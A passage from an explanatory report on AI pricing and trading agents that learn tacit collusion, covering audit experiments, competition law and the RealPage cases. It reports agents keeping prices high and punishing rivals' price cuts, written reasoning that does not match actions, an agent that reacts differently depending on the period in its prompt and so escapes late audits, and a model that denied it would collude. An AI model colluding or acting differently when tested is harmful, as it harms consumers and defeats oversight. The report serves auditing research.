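| Training runs with this result | 3 of 3 | 4 of 9 |

The figures above the last row come from the first training run of each kind. Both pairs charge slightly more than the monopoly price and earn about the same, but only the pair trained against the cheating rival enforces its price. A regression on past prices couldn't distinguish the pairs, because their prices rarely change. When Tran and Yu put one agent of each kind in the same market, the audit identified which one enforced the price.

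The enforcement is fragile. Of the nine agents trained against the cheating rival, two ended up in markets where prices fell to cost or below when they competed against copies of themselves. Another three matched a 10 percent price cut, but the cut was still profitable. Nine runs are too few to show how common enforcement is, since the 95 percent confidence interval for four out of nine is 14 to 79 percent.

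Whether a matched cut pays can depend on when the auditor stops counting. Suppose both firms charge 2.00 and always copy each other's last price. After firm A cuts its price to 1.80, the cut passes back and forth:

| Period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A's price | 2.00 | 1.80 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 2.00 |
| Firm B's price | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| Firm A's profit | 0.333 | 0.421 | 0.237 | 0.421 | 0.237 |

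Firm A gains 0.088 in period 1 and loses 0.097 in period 2, and this pattern repeats. With a discount factor of 0.95, the price cut loses 0.039 if the pattern continues forever. But over nine periods, the length of Tran and Yu's test, it gains 0.045, because the ninth period is profitable. In the enforcing runs, the firms mostly stayed at lower prices instead of alternating so regularly, so the cut lost money even over nine periods.

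Whether a price cut is profitable also depends on its size. In the first enforcing pair, cuts of up to 5 percent were profitable even though the rival matched them, because the pair's price was above the monopoly level and both firms earned slightly more if they moved down to 1.90 together. A 20 percent cut lost money.

The result also depends on what happened before the cut. When the researchers first held both firms at 2.00 for eight periods, a 10 percent cut paid in almost all of these pairs. An auditor who tried only one cut from one starting point could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about either kind of agent.

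### A price war the agents rarely tried

The agents trained against the cheating rival matched its price cuts, but they would have earned more overall by responding with a much lower price. This would have reduced their profit at first, but the rival would have stopped cheating for ten periods. None of the agents learned to start such a price war. Each tried one only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to a cut, too rarely for the training method to reinforce it. Q-learning agents, which try every price at random, learned the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but they had 30 times as much experience.

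Tran and Yu then replaced one in ten of the agent's responses with a price war during training. In all four runs the agent learned to start price wars on its own, but in three of them it did so mostly in situations like those where the researchers had forced one. In one run, a 20 percent price cut in period 3 started a price war that cost the deviator almost four periods' worth of Nash profit, while the same cut in period 51 cost it 0.4 periods' worth. The agent's prompt showed the period number, and its training sessions had lasted only 16 periods. An auditor who tested this agent late in a session would have missed the price war.

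Training agents against copies of themselves didn't produce punishment in any run. The copies never cut their prices systematically during training, so the agents had no reason to learn a response. This may reassure firms that train pricing agents this way, but the largest model Tran and Yu trained had about four billion parameters, and they trained it for at most a few hundred rounds.

### Pricing agents with only a prompt

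Most firms would probably use a commercial language model with a prompt and no further training. Tran and Yu tested this kind of agent too. Their results for five of the models, all of which anyone can download, show how much the currency mattered:

| Model | Price index, unit cost 1 | Price index, unit cost 10 | Response to a best-response cut, unit cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.02 | 1.87 | 0.17 |
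| Qwen3-8B | 1.86 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Phi-4 | 0.85 | −0.09 | 0.03 |

Phi-4's prices look close to a cartel's at a unit cost of 1, but slightly more competitive than the Nash equilibrium at a unit cost of 10. Qwen3-32B was the only model that followed the price cut by more than a best-responding firm would, but its myopic placebo did the same.

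GPT-5.2, by contrast, matched a 10 percent cut almost exactly when given the profitability version of Fish and colleagues' instructions. Its response was 1.01, compared with 0.37 for a best-responding firm. A myopic version did not match the cut. The result fits the earlier prisoner's dilemma experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, where GPT-5.2 played mostly tit-for-tat.

But a tendency to punish price cuts didn't reliably produce high profits. Only two of GPT-5.2's eight sessions reached cartel-like prices, and its average profit was not significantly above the Nash level. In two others, prices were still falling when the session ended after 100 periods. Fish and colleagues' sessions were three times as long, so the two studies may have measured different stages of the same process. The deviator's gain was also too variable to show whether cutting the price was profitable, so the finding of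 punishment is based on the size of the response.

### Trading agents with only a prompt

Tran and Yu also had language models trade in the Kyle market, where informed traders collude by placing smaller orders than they would under competition. The competitive order grows with the amount of random trading by others. Most of the models that answered without step-by-step reasoning hardly adjusted to it. If two traders each order $b$ units for every unit by which the asset is worth more than average, their collusion index is

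$$\Delta = 4\left(1 - \frac{\sqrt{2}\,b}{s}\right)$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the random orders relative to that of the asset's value. With $b$ fixed at 0.88, the index is −6.0 when $s$ is 0.5 and 1.5 when $s$ is 2. The traders appear extremely competitive in the first market and more collusive than a cartel in the second, although they follow the same rule in both. Two Qwen3-8B traders produced nearly this pattern, with indices of −5.1 and 1.4.

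The tests found no clear evidence that any trader punished a deviation unless the researchers had told it to. Of 140 tests, two showed a significant response, and chance alone would produce about three. But in 116 of these tests the traders saw only the total of all orders, a setting where the audit had also failed to detect agents that were told to punish. The other 24 tests are more informative because they would usually have detected a response of 0.06 or 0.16, depending on the type of deviation. None of them found a significant response. But most of the traders were earning no more than the Nash profit, so they had no cartel to protect, and the tests don't show how they would behave if they had one.

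The researchers also forced deviations on Q-learning traders. With normal noise, the rival didn't respond, and the deviation earned an extra 23 percent of one period's Nash profit. With low noise, where Dou and colleagues had found price triggers, the rival traded more aggressively, but the deviation still gained about 1 percent. These results support Dou and colleagues' explanation based on learning bias more strongly than the idea that threats hold the traders back.

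### Should an auditor trust what agents write?

The forced deviations directly test whether agents act as their written reasoning suggests. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 percent of its responses, and it did punish price cuts. Some smaller models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16 percent of responses but never retaliated. When Qwen3-8B traders could exchange messages, 79 to 84 percent of the messages proposed acting together, but none contained a threat and no trader responded to a deviation. Nakamura and colleagues found a similar mismatch between messages and actions in their regret tests on teams of language models.

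Enforcement can also occur without any written sign. The trained pair that matched price cuts wrote no notes, so an auditor reading its output would have seen only prices. Tran and Yu cite a 2026 study by Lee and Park, which found that monitoring agents' reasoning text misses collusion. Asking the model directly is no more reliable. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant into collusion, it said it would not.

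Written plans are still worth collecting because they can suggest why an agent keeps its price high and which price cuts an auditor should try. But if a plan doesn't match the agent's response to a forced price cut, the response is better evidence of enforcement because it shows what the agent actually charges, which is what affects a rival's profit.

### Problems with testing commercial agents

The comparison between copied markets works best when auditors run the model on their own computers. Tran and Yu measured how closely the copies matched when no deviation was forced. The agents in the two copies gave identical answers in 94 to 98 percent of cases with a model on Tran and Yu's own server, but in only 23 to 45 percent with a model accessed through OpenAI's programming interface, because OpenAI doesn't guarantee that the same seed will produce the same answer. These differences didn't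 bias the test towards finding or missing punishment, but they made the estimates less precise, so an auditor would need more sessions.

Small changes to a prompt can also change how an agent behaves. Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34" to the prompts of 19 trained pricing agents. Sixteen of them then opened at exactly that price in at least 97 percent of sessions, although none had done so without the line. Twelve kept charging it in at least 90 percent of periods. An auditor would therefore learn little about a firm's agent by testing the model without the firm's prompt. The audit should start with that exact prompt, including its notes and currency, and then change one element at a time.

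The range of models tested is narrow too. Besides the downloadable models, of up to 120 billion parameters, Tran and Yu tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4-nano, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. Of these four, GPT-5.2 was the only one they tested in the pricing game and the only one they ran at high reasoning effort. They did not test other developers' leading models or agents that use software tools, and newer models have since appeared. GPT-5.2 punished price cuts when smaller models didn't, so it would be risky to assume that these newer models behave like the smaller ones.

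The tests are hardest to run in a live market, because an auditor can't copy its customers or the rival firms' agents. Tran and Yu suggest testing a deployed agent in a simulated replica of its market, or comparing forced price cuts across similar real markets. A replica may leave out something the agent normally responds to. Real markets avoid that problem, but no two are identical, so the auditor would need a larger response or many more tests to tell punishment from ordinary price changes.

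## Who could run such an audit, and what would it prove in law?

Even if an audit proved that two pricing agents punish each other's price cuts, their owners might not have broken the law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts applying it have looked for an agreement between competitors. Article 101 of the EU's competition rules covers agreements and "concerted practices", a looser form of cooperation. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* explains that US judges have looked for a "meeting of minds" and EU judges for a "concurrence of wills".

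In the same article, Harrington describes a typical cartel in three steps. Firms communicate, they adopt strategies that reward high prices and punish low ones, and prices rise. Only the first step is illegal. A firm may legally raise its price hoping rivals will follow, and keep it high because it fears their reaction, as long as it has not communicated with them about pricing. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism. In 1988 Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, called such pricing undesirable but saw no workable remedy, because a court can hardly order a firm to ignore how its competitors will react.

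Plaintiffs who have only parallel prices need "plus factors", facts that make an agreement more likely than independent decisions. Successful cases have almost always included evidence of communication. Proof of punishment is a weak substitute, because fear of retaliation also sustains lawful parallel pricing.

### Can programs make an agreement?

Harrington argues that managers at two firms have no agreement if they independently buy learning programs without foreseeing that the programs will collude. The programs themselves might have one, but only if each understood that the other was keeping its price high on the same understanding. He doubts that a court would accept that programs had such an understanding. In 2017, the US Department of Justice similarly told the OECD, an international economic organisation, that independently adopting similar pricing algorithms was unlikely to create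 liability without concerted action.

Lawyers at the firm Hausfeld disagreed, arguing that programmers can make their software comply with the law. Harrington replied that the law currently requires only that programs not communicate in ways that would be illegal for managers. Programs that coordinate through prices alone would comply, but those that coordinate through messages unrelated to ordinary business would not. For language-model agents, a log of messages to a rival could therefore matter more in court than a convincing deviation test, even though Tran and Yu found that such messages are a poor guide to what agents do.

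An audit could also weaken the managers' defence, because a manager who keeps using the firm's agent after reading that it punishes price cuts can no longer claim to be unaware of this. However, that knowledge alone is not an agreement with another firm.

### Prohibiting the rule itself

Harrington's 2018 proposal would remove the need to find an agreement. He would prohibit certain pricing rules outright if they support supracompetitive prices, because an authority can examine a program but not a manager's plans. The authority could look for a prohibited rule by reading the code or querying the program.

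Reading the code may work for a Q-learning agent, but it reveals little about a neural network. Querying the program is also difficult, because there may be too many possible inputs to try and the program may have changed since it set the suspicious prices. To limit the inputs, Harrington suggests varying only the rivals' prices, under a representative sample of cost and demand conditions. He also expects that a program may keep adjusting without changing the property that matters. Either assumption could fail. One of Tran and Yu's agents reacted very differently to the same price cut depending on the period number in its prompt, which a sample of cost and demand conditions would not have covered.

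A published test would let firms check their own programs regularly, or prevent them from learning prohibited rules. Harrington left the choice of rules to future research, which would have three stages:

1. Train agents in simulated markets, some of which end up competitive and some collusive.
2. Look for properties that appear only in the rules behind high prices.
3. Retrain the agents with those properties prohibited, and check that high prices become rarer and competitive prices are not distorted.

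Courthoud's experiment shows why the last stage is necessary, since his agents kept prices high even when they couldn't see their rival's price.

Harrington suggests using Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act as the legal basis, which prohibits unfair methods of competition and does not require an agreement. In cartel cases, the commission has used it mainly against firms that invited a rival to collude, when there was no evidence that the rival accepted.

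### Where to draw the line

One objection is that competing firms also react to each other's prices. Harrington replies that the legitimate uses of pricing software don't require a firm to influence what its rivals charge next. Software can estimate demand, find the best price for current conditions, adjust it quickly and tailor it to each customer. Some of these uses make collusion harder, because random price experiments disrupt coordination and rivals can't easily monitor prices that differ from customer to customer.

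Price matching is a harder case. A shop that promises to match any competitor's price offers its customers a benefit, but it also gives rivals less reason to undercut it. If a rival cut its price, the shop would match the full cut, as Tran and Yu's enforcing agents did, while a best-responding firm would match only part of it. A law that allowed no more than a best response would ban the shop's promise, but a law that allowed full matching would also permit the enforcing agents' behaviour.

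Harrington's criterion avoids this choice by testing whether a program's price depends on how it predicts rivals will react. A program would be collusive if it kept its price high only because a cut would start a price war. This is hard to test on one program alone, because "always charge 1.81" can be the best rule against a rival that punishes price cuts and a mistake against one that doesn't. An auditor would therefore need to examine both firms.

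He proposes judging any list of prohibited rules by its likelihood ratio:

$$LR = \frac{\Pr(\text{prohibited} \mid \text{collusive})}{\Pr(\text{prohibited} \mid \text{competitive})}$$

A ratio near 1 means the list flags competing firms almost as often as colluding ones. Harrington accepts that his approach would fail if every property that helps firms collude also made them more efficient.

### When competitors share a program

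Competitors that buy software from the same company may have agreed with each other to do so, or each may have chosen it independently. *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement* (Harrington, 2024) proposes distinguishing these cases by checking whether the software's users charge more, on average, where a larger share of firms use it.

In his model, the software company wants to design a program for which firms will pay as much as possible. In an invented market, many similar firms have a unit cost of 1, and each firm's average sales are 10 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rivals' average price. At the competitive price of 4, each firm earns 18.

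If half the firms use a program that charges 5, the best price for the others is 4.14. A user then earns 18.3 before paying for the program, while a firm without it earns 19.8 because it can undercut the users. The high price makes the program less attractive to buy, so if firms decide independently, the company selling it does better to keep the average price at 4 and help its clients adjust to changes in demand. But if the firms have agreed that all will adopt the program or none will, none can stay out and benefit from the others' high prices, so the company maximises the users' joint profit.

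If $\theta$ is the share of firms using the program, the users' average prices are

$$\bar p_{\text{independent}} = \frac{\mu+bc}{2b-d}, \qquad \bar p_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{2b\,[\mu+(b-d\theta)c]+d^2\theta(1-\theta)c}{2b\,[2b-d(1+\theta)]+d^2\theta(1-\theta)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average level of demand, $c$ is unit cost, and $b$ and $d$ measure how a firm's sales respond to its own price and its rivals' prices. In the example, $\mu=10$, $b=2$ and $c=d=1$:

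| Share of firms using the program | Users' price, independent decisions | Users' price, agreement | Other firms' price, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.00 | 4.22 | 4.02 |
| 50% | 4.00 | 4.51 | 4.07 |
| 75% | 4.00 | 4.92 | 4.18 |
| 100% | 4.00 | 5.50 | – |

To run the test, an authority needs to know which firms use the program, what they charge and what else affects their prices. It can compare different places or periods. Harrington prefers this to comparing users with non-users, because firms with low costs may be more likely to adopt. But if high-cost firms adopt first, the users' average price may fall as the program spreads, even if they have an agreement. If the program spreads fastest in cities with growing demand, innocent firms could look guilty.

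Harrington links the result to the European Court of Justice's 2016 *Eturas* decision. A booking website had told travel agencies that it was capping their discounts. The court held that agencies aware of the message could be presumed to have joined a concerted practice unless, for example, they publicly distanced themselves from it or reported it. Harrington considers a firm that pays for a collusive program more culpable than an agency that only received a message. This applies only if the firm knew that the program was available to its competitors and designed to reduce competition. His price test provides evidence about the program's design but not about what the firm knew.

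In the United States, the test could help plaintiffs show that an agreement is plausible, as *Twombly* requires. It can't prove the agreement by itself, because the model leaves out other reasons for prices to rise with adoption. Programs might learn to punish each other or make similar mistakes about demand, either of which could also explain why the German petrol stations fit Harrington's prediction.

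### The rental-software cases

The largest dispute over shared pricing software has so far produced settlements but no verdict. The U.S. Department of Justice sued RealPage in August 2024 and later added six landlords as defendants. According to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the complaint alleged that landlords had agreed to share confidential data through the software and to use a product designed to align their prices. For example, the software would not recommend a rent below a floor based on competitors' data, but it could recommend one above the corresponding ceiling. None of these allegations required proof that a program had learned to punish price cuts.

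A federal judge approved RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The settlement includes no financial penalty or admission of wrongdoing (The Real Deal, 2025, *RealPage settles DOJ antitrust suit*). With limited exceptions, RealPage may no longer use competing landlords' confidential data when it recommends a rent. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. Landlords must be free to reject recommendations. The terms last seven years, though the department can end them after four.

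Renters have also settled with 41 landlords for \$359.9 million. International Business Times UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?* reports that a court gave final approval on 15 October 2026 without ruling on the allegations, which the landlords deny. The renters' claims against RealPage and the remaining landlords continue. The formula for dividing the money assumes overcharges of 2 to 13 percent, depending on the market, but these are estimates rather than court findings.

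The judgment that the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) proposed in its settlement with RealPage gives an outside monitor unusual access to the company's software. The monitor can inspect the code and obtain documents showing how RealPage trains its models and sets rents. The monitor serves for three years, and the department can add up to 18 months. The monitor's listed powers don't include running the software on chosen inputs, but a general clause allows whatever steps the monitor and the department consider necessary.

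The judgment restricts what data the software can use, and the monitor could help check compliance by running it. The monitor could ask for a recommended rent, change only the confidential data of competing buildings nearby, and ask again. If the recommendation changed, the software would probably be using prohibited data. This test would be much easier than finding out whether landlords' programs punish one another, but it would miss prohibited data used to train the model.

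### State laws and European powers

Assembly Bill 325, an amendment to California's antitrust law that took effect in January 2026, prohibits using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy, or coercing others to adopt its recommended prices. The term covers methods that two or more people use and that rely on competitors' data. Plaintiffs must still plausibly allege a conspiracy, but they don't have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. Two firms that had each trained their own agent would probably fall outside the new prohibitions.

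New York's 2025 law applies only to rented homes. As enacted, it covers landlords who knowingly or recklessly set rents using recommendations from software that pools several owners' data, even if the landlords never contact one another. Neither state's law requires firms to keep logs or gives an authority a new power to query the software or run it in a test environment. Officials would have to use their general powers to demand records, and private plaintiffs would have to rely on the exchange of evidence during a lawsuit. The Department of Justice can also demand documents, written answers and testimony.

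Public statements by authorities mostly concern pricing algorithms in general, not AI agents that learn to coordinate. When RealPage settled, the head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division said that competing companies "must make independent pricing decisions", according to RISMedia. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority warned in 2018 that an industry relying on a single pricing algorithm could gain the ability and incentive to raise prices. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors hold firms responsible for their algorithms, much as they are for their employees. The guidelines leave open whether it is an infringement when two agents learn to punish each other.

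In ordinary cartel investigations, UK and EU authorities can demand information and inspect business premises, but their explicit powers over algorithms come mainly from laws aimed at the largest digital platforms. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the UK authority order a firm designated under it to perform a specified test. The EU's Digital Markets Act lets the Commission demand access to a designated platform's data and algorithms, and information about its tests. Most retailers and landlords are outside both regimes.

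None of these rules requires an ordinary seller to keep the price probabilities that a regret audit needs, or to save a copy of each version of its agent. By the time an authority investigates, there may be a record of the prices but no copy of the agent that set them.

### How often would the test be right?

Suppose an authority audits 1,000 markets, 2 percent of which are collusive. Its test catches 80 percent of the collusive markets and wrongly flags 5 percent of the competitive ones:

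| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusive | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Competitive | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Only about a quarter of the flagged markets are collusive, although the test has a likelihood ratio of 16. Competitive markets are so common that a small error rate produces most of the flags. The test is still useful for choosing whom to investigate, because 65 markets picked at random would include only one or two collusive ones.

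A flag alone would not be enough to win a case. US civil antitrust plaintiffs must show that their claim is more likely true than not. A flag would meet that standard for collusion only if the test wrongly flagged no more than about 1.6 percent of competitive markets. Plaintiffs would also have to prove an agreement, which the test doesn't measure.

The same flag justifies much more confidence that there is collusion when other evidence already points to it. If that evidence puts the probability at 30 percent, a flag raises it to 87 percent, provided the test's errors are unrelated to the other evidence. A second test could help in the same way, but not if both tests rely on the same wrong estimate of costs.

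A stricter test might catch half of the collusive markets and wrongly flag only 1 percent of the others. Half of its 20 or so flags would be correct, but it would miss ten collusive markets instead of four. This is why Harrington doesn't recommend simply choosing the rule with the highest likelihood ratio.

An authority could use the original test to set low-risk markets aside, since only 0.4 percent of the markets the test doesn't flag are collusive. Clearing a firm already under suspicion is harder, because if the probability of collusion was 30 percent before the test, a pass lowers it only to 8 percent. A pass also applies only to the version of the agent and the conditions that the authority tested, and it is weaker evidence if the firm could tailor the agent to the test beforehand.

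All these percentages are invented. An authority could estimate the error rates by testing the audit on simulated agents whose rules it knows, but it would have to show that those rates also hold for the firms it audits. It would also need an estimate of how common collusion is, because that largely determines how likely a flagged firm is to be colluding.
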